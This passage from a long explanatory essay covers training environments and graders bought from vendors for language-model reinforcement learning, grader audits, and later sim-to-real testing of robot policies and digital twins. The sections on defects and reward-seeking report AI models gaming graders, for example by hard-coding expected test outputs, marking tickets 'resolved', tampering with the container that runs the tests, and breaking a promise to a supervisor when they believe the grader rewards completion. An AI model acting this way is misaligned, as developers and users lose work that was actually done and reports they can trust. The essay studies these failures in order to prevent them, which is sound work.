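The tokamak teams each relied on a single simulator or a single family of simulators. An AI developer that trains a language model to file expenses or repair software may use thousands of training environments, bought from a dozen or more vendors. Each environment is a supplied model, with the vendor as the modelling team and the developer as the optimizing team.

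Software is easier to copy than a plasma, but the grader is hard to get right because it must judge automatically whether work is good. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that reinforcement learning optimizes what a grader rewards rather than what its designer intended, so the grader's errors become part of the trained model's behaviour.

### Vendors, experts and prices

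In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that sold environments (*RL Environments and RL for Science*). Most had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hired overseas developers to imitate the pages of sites such as DoorDash. Developers who copy a site from the outside presumably have to guess many of the rules behind its pages, such as what happens when two customers order the last portion.

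Software engineers build the copy, and contractors from the relevant profession, such as accountants or doctors, usually design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what the grader should reward. Three groups therefore each hold part of the knowledge needed to judge a task. The engineers know how the copy behaves, the accountant knows what a correct tax return looks like, and the AI developer knows how it will train its model. Contracts with the experts typically last at least three months, so the accountant may have left by the time somebody first questions the grader.

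According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which is still far less than developers spend on computing.

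Mechanize, one of the vendors, estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. The company argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that paying much less than $500 for a task is a false economy. Mechanize has an interest in higher prices, but its basic point is sound, since a faulty $200 task can waste far more than $200 in computing.

Later figures suggest the market has grown, though few separate environments from other training data. Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, raised $40 million from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In September, the training-data provider Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Sacra's *Labor and Distribution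 Edge over Fleet* roughly estimates that Fleet, an environment vendor, had $60 million in annualized revenue in April 2026. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, some of which also supply environments, according to a Forbes report described in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

The amount of training has also grown. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that agents are now trained on about a million environments, and cites one model whose training took more than 100 million rollouts. People can read only a tiny fraction of those rollouts, so even a defect that a reader would notice immediately can go unseen and shape the model.

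A vendor that sells the same environment to several developers passes any defects to all of them. Defects can also last. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, and that developers pay for such copies once and reuse them for later models. The real websites keep changing, so an accurate copy can become outdated, as did the assumption that Ariane's horizontal bias would stay within its limit.

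### Defects and the lessons they teach

*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a guest post by Auriel W for the newsletter Latent Space, describes recurring defects in environments, with examples of what a model learns from them. Auriel W worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and has spent about five years reading records of what agents do in training.

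One example is a sales agent working in a mock customer database. When many agents use the database at once, it returns records that are several minutes old. The agent makes a sensible decision based on an old record, and the grader marks it down because the decision doesn't fit the current record. After enough of these episodes, the agent learns to avoid the correct procedure and send customers promotional e-mails instead. More training makes the problem worse because it keeps penalizing sensible decisions.

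| Defect | Assumption that fails | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Reading a record gives its current value | To avoid the correct procedure |
| State left over from an earlier episode | Every attempt starts clean | To repeat or avoid actions that had nothing to do with its score |
| A default value returned when a call takes too long | A reply means that the call worked | That calls always succeed, so there is no need to retry |
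| Actions that the real product lacks | The copy and the product offer the same controls | To rely on a shortcut that won't exist |
| Clean, complete data | Real records have no typing errors or gaps | Nothing about messy records, which it first meets in real use |
| Reward for marking a support ticket "resolved" | A resolved ticket means a solved problem | To click "resolve" |
| Reward for passing a few visible tests | Code that passes the tests is correct | To write the expected outputs into the code |
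| Rewards rounded to the same value | Better work gets a higher score | To treat excellent and mediocre work alike |

A vendor could miss the stale-data defect in a demonstration, because a single agent may not put enough load on the database to cause it. The timeout defect is similar, since calls slow down mainly when the system is busy. The buyer therefore has to test the environment with as many simultaneous agents as it will use in training.

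Auriel W recommends that an environment stop with an error as soon as something breaks, so that the team can discard the episode before the model learns from it. If more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment, the team should repair the environment before blaming the model. This advice, including the 5% limit, comes from experience rather than measurement. An average of 5% could hide a task that fails every time, so it makes sense to count failures for each task.

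Some environments also include a simulated customer. In a banking task from τ²-bench, a public customer service benchmark, the customer asks whether her spending qualifies her for a refund of her card's annual fee, and gives her date of birth and address when the agent asks. Real customers may give an old address, refuse to answer or lose patience. An agent trained only with cooperative customers could learn to skip confirmations that real people need. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that interest was growing in tasks where an agent and a user exchange several messages, which would make assumptions about users' behavior more important.

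A buyer with records of real conversations can test a simulated customer before training. It could compare how often real and simulated customers leave out a necessary fact, contradict themselves or give up. It could also run the same agent with several simulated customers to see whether the agent's success depends on one of them. Similar results across the simulated customers would be only weak evidence that they behave like real ones, especially if the same language model plays them all, because they would share its tendencies.

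### Counting errors in graders

Most vendors keep their environments secret, so the best measurements come from public benchmarks, whose graders anyone can run. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official graders of six agent benchmarks. They submitted attempts they had built to be right or wrong and checked whether the grader scored each one correctly. Many of the wrong attempts were near misses, such as a reference solution with one step removed.

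| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near miss; on 24 more, an agent that does nothing passes the main check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks get a different verdict when the same answer is graded twice; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
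| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a faulty result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 tasks accept a faulty result |

On 23 of the τ²-bench tasks, the grader checked nothing else, so an agent that did nothing got full marks. On the 33 tasks where the grader accepted at least one near miss, such as skipping a required step or getting one detail slightly wrong, it caught only 53% of a task's near misses on average.

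Two graders in Agents' Last Exam accept wrong work because they check for features that it can share with correct work. One grades a program that processes transactions by comparing five totals, without checking which customer each transaction belongs to, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. The other passes an analysis of survival times in which random numbers replace the data.

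Graders can also be too strict. Of the 158 suspected defects in Agents' Last Exam that remained after a review, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One grader gives a score of zero for a standard way of writing a command. Overly strict grading was more common in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recount that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The benchmark's maintainers chose 500 tasks from those that passed the review. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

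These counts show that expert authorship is not enough to prevent defects, since specialists wrote or reviewed many of the graders. They do not measure the defect rate in commercial environments or how often an ordinary agent would exploit a defect. The six benchmarks received different tests, so the table cannot rank them.

### Changes that nobody asked for

A grader can check everything the user requested and still miss harm elsewhere. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested two sets of environments by adding an unrequested change to correct runs.

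In one AppWorld task, an agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two, and the run still passed. The grader matches each request to its recipient but doesn't count the requests, so it can't distinguish the duplicate from the original. Runs with a duplicate passed in all three versions of this task and in all three versions of a task about adding songs to a queue. Adding a check on the number of new records made the grader reject all six duplicates and still accept the correct runs.

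WorkArena, which imitates office work in a browser, has a safeguard against this kind of error. A script in the page sets a flag when the agent fills in a field outside the task. The safeguard works only if the flag is still there when the grader runs, but the flag is stored in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page. When the grader ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. When it ran after each field, it still passed the eight runs in which the extra field was a text or reference field and came last.

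Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so these results do not show how common such errors are. In the same tests, neither grader passed a run in which Abrich had confirmed missing or incorrect work. Agents do sometimes repeat an action, however. In AppWorld's own earlier runs, agents sent the same payment request twice in 29 failed attempts.

### How training uses a grader's mistakes

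Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task. In a simple version, the strength with which training reinforces an attempt is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward in its group. Suppose a model tries a hard task eight times. Seven honest attempts fail and get 0, while one attempt tricks the grader and gets 1. The average is 0.125, so training pushes the model towards the trick with a strength of 0.875 and away from each honest attempt with a strength of 0.125. If two honest attempts had succeeded, the trick would get 0.625, and so would each honest success. A flaw therefore has the most influence on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare.

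When a model learns to exploit a task, its pass rate rises, which looks like learning the task itself. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones. A developer who looks only at pass rates would drop an exploited task for the same reason, but only after training the exploit into the model.

Abrich's duplicate payment requests have a different effect. The correct run and the run with the duplicate both get full marks, so training doesn't favour either. If a model already tends to repeat a request when it is unsure whether the first one worked, training will not correct that tendency. A search for exploits that raise the score would not find this flaw, because the duplicate adds nothing to the score. According to Abrich, three published training methods used a set of tasks that includes the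 payment tasks.

Broken tasks waste training because an agent that fails an impossible task gets the same low reward as one that makes a mistake, so the reward carries little information. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites with 6,842 tasks. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed.

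The researchers then built a system to find and repair the defects. It raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8%, and the share that human testers completed from 36.9% to 91.4%. Simple automatic checks for broken links and invalid data raised the share of possible tasks only to 53.2%, and human testers completed fewer tasks than before. Small policies trained with the full system succeeded 58.7% of the time in simulated websites they had not seen. Without the part of the system that checks whether each task is possible, the figure was 38.5%.

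This is some of the most direct evidence that repairing an environment improves the policy trained in it. However, the policies had fewer than 10 million parameters, and a large language model might react differently to the same defects. The websites were also unedited output from a language model, which a careful vendor would not sell, but a lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many bad environments come from hastily generated copies of websites.

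### Learning to please the grader

Besides tricks for single tasks, a model may learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user asked for. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect with ordinary tests, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

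Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

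A copy from early in the run broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The supposed grader's influence therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In coding tests where the disagreement was only about style, the models also followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

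Training on flawed graders probably makes this worse. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, in which training on open cheating increased misaligned behaviour in situations unlike the training tasks. Telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed can partly reduce this effect. The o3 results do not give a rate for released models, which do receive safety training.

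Buying a wider variety of environments may not solve the problem. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simplified mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because guessing what a grader wants can earn reward in every environment, while a trick specific to one mock database works only there. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread during training. It also predicts that greater variety, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments.

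Domain randomization has a similar limit, since it can't remove an error that every version of a simulator shares. Varied environments still share a grader that decides the reward, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the intended task. Variety is still useful, but the graders also need to be sound.

### Checking an environment before accepting it

A buyer can run many of the checks with little effort before paying. One is to confirm that the vendor's reference solution passes in the buyer's own system. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues installed 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution failed on 22 and produced no verdict on 10 more, and one environment could not be built. Half of the tasks were therefore unusable on the new system, although the fault may have been in the installation rather than in the tasks.

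An environment should fail an attempt that does nothing, as well as a crude rule that ignores the substance of the task. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment in which a model must diagnose why a training job on GPUs is failing. In an early version, extra information in the prompt gave away the answers, and a rule that only looked for keywords scored a perfect 1.000. After the developers repaired the environment, the same rule scored 0.296. A model trained in the early version could have reached a perfect score without learning anything about faulty training jobs.

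The next test attempts are near misses, which should fail, and correct solutions that look unusual, which should pass. To check the attempts themselves, Zhang, Bai and colleagues delete one check from the grader and see whether any verdict changes. If none does, the attempts are too weak to show whether that check works. The researchers also grade everything three times, which would expose a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts.

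For tasks that change stored data, the buyer should compare the data before and after an attempt and look for changes made without a reason. An agent's own account is poor evidence, because the agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Stored data is better evidence, but only if the agent cannot set the value that decides the reward without doing the work. In Auriel W's example, the agent earns a reward just by clicking "resolve".

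#### Blind solves and pass rates

In a blind solve, a second expert does the task without seeing the reference solution. This is particularly valuable when no model can solve a task, because the task may be hard or its grader may reject every correct answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that the leading cause of false failures was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the grader. If both derive the answer in the same wrong way, the reference passes and every correct answer fails. The second expert should therefore use a different method where possible. The *K2-Horizon* team trusts a hard task only after an independent check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem.

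Some failures are the model's own mistakes. On one materials-science task, the model had to convert a quantity from GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹, and in all four attempts it divided by 1,000 when it should have multiplied. Dropping every task with a score of zero would have removed this useful task.

Buyers also set limits on the pass rate. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the rewards in a group are equal and the formula above gives zero for each attempt, so the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Those two rules are not equivalent. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

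1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. A buyer that rejects every task with no success in 64 attempts would therefore lose about a quarter of such tasks. A blind solve can keep these tasks from being rejected. High pass rates also need checking, because they may come from an exploit.

#### Reading attempts and protecting the grader

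Somebody has to read the transcripts, which record what the agent did, and that person should know the kind of work the agent is doing. An engineer may see that a support ticket is marked "resolved" and miss the unhappy customer an experienced support worker would notice. The highest-scoring attempts are the best place to start, since exploits will be among them. A few failed attempts from each task are also worth reading, because an overly strict grader will have rejected good work.

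The agent should not be able to tamper with the grader. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any task. The official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent could change, and accepted the output as valid. Interviewees also described a leak to Barber and Denain, in which a model finds the solution by looking up later versions of the program it is supposed to repair. Running the grader elsewhere prevents tampering, but does not fix a grader that accepts duplicate payments.

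Hidden measurements can reveal exploits during training. The catalogue in Hugging Face's *Environments* includes one environment built to study such exploits. The model has to defend an assigned answer, and the reward is highest when it marks exactly eight statements as claims, regardless of their quality. Four other measurements detect whether the model is working on the format instead of the argument. They don't affect the reward, so training doesn't directly encourage the model to manipulate them. A buyer could ask a vendor for similar unrewarded checks, such as a count of records changed outside the task.

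#### Terms to agree with the vendor

A purchase contract can require a handoff record, the name of a domain expert who will answer questions, and notice of every new version. The notices matter because even a small change to a grader changes what training rewards. Training runs on different versions are not comparable, and a repaired grader may lower a model's score even though the model is no worse.

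The buyer should also tell the vendor how it will use the environment, because this affects how good the grader has to be. Developers sometimes train a model to imitate a single good solution instead of using reinforcement learning. A person can check that solution, so a mediocre grader may be good enough. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores many attempts that nobody reads, so it has to be much better. A buyer that wants to keep its training plans secret can still tell the vendor the training method and the number of attempts without naming the model or its purpose.

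Most of these practices come from interviews, audits and engineers' experience. The audits show that the checks find real defects, and the experiment with generated websites suggests that repairs can produce better policies. This evidence doesn't include a comparison between buyers who use the full set of checks and buyers who don't, which would be stronger.

### Buying or building

A developer that builds its own environments avoids paying a vendor's profit margin and keeps its priorities confidential. It may also know the subject better, particularly if the task is AI research. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team for human data. Google already owns many of the office programs that these environments imitate and can see how people use them.

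Vendors can find dozens of accountants or lawyers faster than most AI developers could hire them. Managing those experts is difficult for anyone, and one researcher worried about contractors secretly using language models to do the work. A model trained on such tasks would learn from another model's output instead of an accountant's expertise. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen vendors and requires most of them to use specific software frameworks. Such a requirement should at least prevent some of the conflicts that Garlan and colleagues met when they combined parts from different makers.

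Companies can also generate coding tasks automatically from public software projects. SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 proposed changes to programs and kept 21,336 tasks, or roughly 5%. For each task, at least one test had to fail before the original programmer's change, and the change had to make every failing test pass without breaking any others. These checks confirm that the original change passes and the unchanged program fails, but they don't show that the tests would reject an almost correct solution.

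Letting AI write the graders saves more labour but introduces different errors. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared their own grader-writing system with seven general-purpose systems, all running the same model, on Terminal-Bench. Their system's graders rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The other systems' graders accepted between 30% and 42%. An in-house team that replaced human-written graders with AI-written ones could therefore stop its model from learning to cheat, but often give it no credit for correct work.

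The companies that make the original software may be the best source of knowledge about it. Barber and Denain note that a firm like Salesforce understands the unusual cases in its own product better than anyone else, and several AI developers have partnered with such firms. Other firms refuse to cooperate, including Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its site. A developer training a shopping agent for Amazon therefore has to use a copy of the site built without Amazon's help.

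Environments built in-house can still involve a handoff, because the engineers who write them and the researchers who train in them may work in different groups. The researchers also still benefit when a lenient grader makes their model look good. One reasonable compromise is to buy the copied software and have an internal group, separate from the researchers, write or at least check the graders. The developer would then need its own domain experts, the expense many buyers are trying to avoid.

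## Moving to the real system and keeping the model current

A language model trained in a copy of a website eventually has to use the real site, and a controller trained in a simulator has to run the real machine. The first real runs also test the model of the site or machine under the conditions the policy tends to reach, which often nobody has measured. The optimizing team has to decide which policy to try, how much freedom to give it, and how large a gap between prediction and measurement should send the model back to its builders.

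### Choosing which policy to try

Real trials are slow, so a team with ten candidate policies will usually use the supplied model to pick two or three to try on the real system. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how well this works for robot arms by running the same policies in a model and on hardware. The policies take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with 1,115 real runs of five policies on nine tabletop tasks. The researchers varied the lighting and image quality, the object layout, the wording of the instruction, and the objects themselves. The best simulator, REALM, had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the real robots. This is a modest result, since a random order of five policies would reach 0.7 or more about 12%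 of the time in any one condition. A second simulator, VLA-Arena, averaged 0.575, but it reproduced the real order exactly when the wording changed and had a correlation of zero when the lighting and image quality changed. Both simulators identified the best real policy in three of the four conditions, so they were equally good for a team that only needs to find the best policy.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of each real scene in less than an hour from a few minutes of video. They put the reconstructed scene into a conventional physics engine and compared each policy's simulated results with 20 real runs in each of six scenes. They also tested the same policies in Libero, a popular hand-designed benchmark. Nearly all the policies succeeded 90 to 95% of the time in Libero, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

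Both groups got better agreement after briefly training the policies on some simulated data, but found that too much of this training made agreement worse. Policies trained on real images can fail in a simulator simply because the images look unfamiliar, and the extra training partly corrects this.

Learned video models can now do this job too, at least in some settings. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo video generator to show what a two-armed robot's cameras would see after each movement. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a smaller model and used a language model to score 4,186 generated runs. Scores included partial credit for progress made before the video went wrong, for instance when an object vanished from the robot's hand.

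| Study | Model | Policies | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | Three existing simulators | 5 | Average rank correlations of 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70; the best rose to 0.875 after brief extra training |
| Jain and colleagues | Simulators built from scans of each scene | 4 | Average correlation of 0.9 between scores; 0.81 in the worst scene |
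| Choromanski and colleagues | Learned video model | 8 | Accurate ranking, but predicted success rates were too low |
| Jeon and colleagues | Learned video model | 8 | Correlation of 0.989 between scores; rank correlation of 0.970 |

The near-perfect agreement that Jeon and colleagues reported is an average over many tasks and places, and it improved as they added trials. Close agreement is harder to get on a single task. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, an open video model, often generated made-up events when the robot touched an object, and that it clearly misranked the policies.

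The direction of the error also differs between models. Veo predicted too few successes, while the model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) predicted slightly too many. In *GroundedDream* (2026), which used a conventional simulator as the reference, two learned models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, so bad policies looked closer to good ones than they were. A team therefore has to measure its own model's bias, because no standard correction to the predicted success rate will work for every model.

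These correlations would probably be lower for policies optimized against the model. The policies in the table learned mainly from recorded demonstrations, not by searching for high scores in the model later used to evaluate them. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model used to train a policy isn't enough on its own to certify it, because training optimizes the policy against the same errors that an audit would have to detect. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing learned simulators under heavy optimization for a related reason. Until someone publishes correlations for policies optimized against the model that evaluates them, a team would do well to rank its candidates in a second model not used in training.

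### Three stages

Once a team has chosen a policy, it can give it control gradually. The table lists what to compare at each stage.

| Stage | What to compare with the model | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|
| The policy runs alongside the existing controller without acting | The real effects of the existing controller's actions; the range of the live measurements | The model mispredicts the existing controller, or live measurements fall outside the range seen in training |
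| The policy acts within narrow limits, with a fallback | The response to each command; the total score under the same limits | A response outside the agreed margin, or a fallback for a reason that never occurred in the model |
| The team widens the limits step by step | The same quantities, in the newly opened range | An error that grows with each step |

In the first stage, often called shadow running, the policy receives live measurements and the team logs its commands without sending them to the machine. This exposes missing sensors, wrong units and commands computed too late. People who know the machine can also review the commands that differ most from the existing controller's. Shadow running can't show what the policy's commands would have done, because the machine still follows the existing controller and stays in the conditions that controller creates.

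In the second stage, the policy's commands might have to stay within 10% of the existing controller's. This limit can change how the policy behaves, so the team has to run the policy in the model again with the limit in place to get predictions it can compare with the measurements. The team also has to test the fallback separately, by handing control back while the machine is in a state that the policy tends to produce, because the existing controller may never have had to recover from that state.

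Success within narrow limits is weak evidence that the model will work within wider ones, so in the third stage the engineers widen the limits in small steps and write down a prediction before each one. Suppose they start from the cooling fan's existing speed of 0.7. The model would be exactly right at 0.75 and 0.8, but at 0.85 it would predict 85 kW of heat removal and the engineers would measure 80 kW. They would discover the error when it was 5 kW, whereas going straight to full speed would have produced an error of 20 kW.

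Some systems don't allow such small steps. A tokamak controller either holds the plasma or loses it, and the Lausanne team limited the risk mainly by having a conventional controller form the plasma first.

### How large a shortfall is too large

Real measurements vary from day to day, so a policy can miss its predicted score by chance. In an invented example, a policy controls the cooling of an office building that uses about 1,000 kWh of electricity a day. The model predicts that the policy will save 120 kWh a day compared with the existing controller.

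The team runs a trial of 25 pairs of days. A coin toss decides which day of each pair the policy controls, and the existing controller runs on the other. Afterwards, the team reruns the model with the actual weather and occupancy, so that an unusually hot month doesn't count as an error in the model. The predicted saving is still 120 kWh, but the measured saving is 70 kWh.

The average shortfall is 50 kWh. It varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 100 kWh, so the standard error of the average is

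100 / √25 = 20 kWh.

The shortfall is 2.5 standard errors. If the model were right, chance would produce a shortfall at least this large in about 1% of trials. A shortfall of 20 kWh would have been unremarkable.

The team should choose its limit before the trial, when nobody has a result to defend. A limit of two standard errors, here 40 kWh, would raise a false alarm in about 3% of trials. It would detect a true shortfall of exactly 40 kWh only half the time, and the true shortfall would have to be about 66 kWh for a 90% chance of detection. Halving these kWh figures takes four times as many days.

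Ruling out chance does not establish exploitation. An error that affects both controllers equally, such as an underestimate of the building's lighting, cancels out of the saving. The error that remains is the model's error for the new policy minus its error for the old controller. Smith and Winkler showed that some of this remaining error is expected for any policy picked from many candidates.

The next step is to find which hours the missing savings should have come from. Perhaps 45 of the 50 kWh belong to two hours each afternoon when the policy switches the chillers off, which the old controller never does. In the model, the walls keep the rooms cool during those hours, but the real rooms warm up and need extra cooling later. Much of the policy's score would then have come from an error in how the model represents the walls. A shortfall spread evenly over the day would probably have a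 more ordinary cause, such as a pump that is less efficient than its data sheet says.

The policy still saved 70 kWh a day, so the owners may want to keep it while the modelling team corrects the model's walls. A shortfall is a reason to distrust the model's other recommendations, but it only sometimes justifies switching the policy off.

### Tracing a shortfall to its cause

The error responsible for a failure is harder to find when its effects appear later. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, propose an automatic method that takes a recording of a real run, replaces what happened at certain steps with the model's predictions, and checks whether the score recovers.

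In one test, a policy for the video game Pong scored 21 in the model but 15 in the "real" game, where the screen occasionally went black. Comparing the images would have flagged all 15 blackout steps, but only two of them made the policy lose points. One of those two came 64 steps before the lost point, so looking only at the moments just before each lost point would have missed it.

Errors can also act together. If correcting either of two errors alone changes nothing but correcting both recovers 6 points, the method assigns 3 points to each. This is their Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages each error's contribution over every possible order of correction. Trying every combination of steps is impossible for a run of about 1,860 steps, so Li and colleagues divide the run in half, discard a half that makes no difference, and divide again. This isolates single steps after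 11 rounds.

The result can go straight to the modelling team as a list of moments to explain. But once a replay departs from the recording, the model has to supply everything that follows, so its inaccuracies affect which of its errors are blamed. The experiments also used only games and simulated tasks. On a real machine, the team would need recordings complete enough to restart the model from any step.

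### Keeping a digital twin in step

A model that passes its trial can become outdated as the machine wears or people change how they use it. A digital twin reduces this problem by comparing each prediction with the new measurement and adjusting itself by part of the difference. For the cooling fan, the twin could keep the formula Q = ks and update the coefficient k after each measurement:

k ← k + g(Q/s − k),

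where g, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the twin responds. A high value follows real changes quickly but also follows noise.

Suppose the filter clogs and the fan loses 5% of its heat removal, so the true coefficient drops from 100 to 95. With g = 0.2, the first measurement moves k to 99, and after ten measurements k is about 95.5. The twin is then nearly exact again at the usual speed of 0.7.

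Updating the twin has not changed the shape of its formula. The real fan still levels off at a speed of 0.8, now at 76 kW, while the twin predicts 95 kW at full speed. No measurement at 0.7 could reveal this difference. A team that optimizes against the updated twin will still wrongly conclude that the fan should run at full speed.

Updating the twin then makes the problem worse. While the fan runs at full speed, the twin receives measurements of 76 kW and lowers k to 76. It then correctly predicts a score of 76 − 20 = 56, so there is no longer a shortfall to alert anyone. But for a speed of 0.8, it now predicts a score of 50.6, when the true score would be 65.8. A new search would therefore choose full speed again, even though 0.8 is better.

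The estimate of k fell from 95 to 76 when the fan sped up, and a clogged filter would not cause that. If an updated parameter changes with the operating conditions, it is probably compensating for a wrong equation. Modelling teams can check for this by plotting each parameter against the conditions in which the twin estimated it.

The US National Academies' 2023 report on research gaps in digital twins called for validation and uncertainty estimation to continue throughout a twin's life, as the physical system, the data and the decisions change. Existing validation methods had been developed for models that stay fixed. Since then, Mertens and Denil have adapted established validation methods to run continuously on a twin, and Li and colleagues have proposed a way to find the errors that matter. Neither approach covers what an operator should do about actions that nobody takes.

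### Paying for data that the policy does not produce

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, May 2026) addresses that question for an operator with many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. The operator has a simulator fitted to past data and uses the policy that performs best in it. Conditions may then drift. The operator can keep the policy, refit the simulator to the data the policy produces, try other actions on every unit, or run a limited experiment on some units.

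If nothing has changed and the simulator is correct, none of the alternatives can beat keeping the policy. If the profit from an action that the policy never takes has changed, refitting may be no help at all. Parikh and colleagues construct a case in which the loss is at least about

D((n − T₀)/2)²,

where n is the number of days, T₀ is the day on which the untried action becomes as good as the current one, and D is how much the untried action improves each day.

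Imagine a vending machine that earns $10 a day with small orders. Large orders would earn $5 a day at first, but that amount rises by 10 cents for each day the operator keeps to small ones, so the two are equal after 50 days. Over 250 days, the best plan switches to large orders on day 150 and earns an extra $10 a day for the remaining 100 days. An operator who never switches misses out on that $1,000. If the period after day 50 were twice as long, the loss would be four times as large. Refitting the simulator every night would not help, because the records contain only small orders.

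Refitting can work if the simulator links the actions to one another. For example, sales when orders are small may reveal the level of demand, which an equation can use to predict the profit on large orders. This works only if the equation is right and the sales are informative. If a machine sells out every day, its sales show only that demand is at least as high as the stock.

Otherwise, somebody has to try the action, which costs money if the action is worse. If one such trial costs at least p when nothing has changed, any procedure with a false-alarm rate α and a chance β of missing a real change has an expected cost of at least p(1 − α − β), however existing records are analysed. With α = 5% and β = 10%, that is 0.85p.

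Parikh and colleagues compared the options on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock cost little, extra data made little difference. When it was expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, a refit that linked the actions was usually best. When it was expensive and demand shifted at most machines in ways not visible in the existing data, experiments earned a median of 72% more than the unchanged policy, while refitting earned 51% more. When nothing had changed, experiments earned about 2% less than refitting. Trying actions on every machine could lose far more, up to 96% with one method.

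The simulator was useful for deciding whether to experiment and for estimating the cost in advance, but it was no better than chance at choosing which experiment to run. That makes sense if the experiment is meant to find the simulator's errors. All of these results come from one simulated business, and the theory assumes many units. The owner of a single machine has no sample of units to set aside, but could run the machine for a few hours a month at speeds the policy avoids.

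### Climate modules in economic models

Economists who calculate how quickly the world should cut its emissions also optimize against a supplied model. They take a few simplified equations from climate science, combine them with a model of the economy, and search for the path of emissions that gives the highest welfare. The best-known example is William Nordhaus's DICE model. Its optimal carbon price is the present value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

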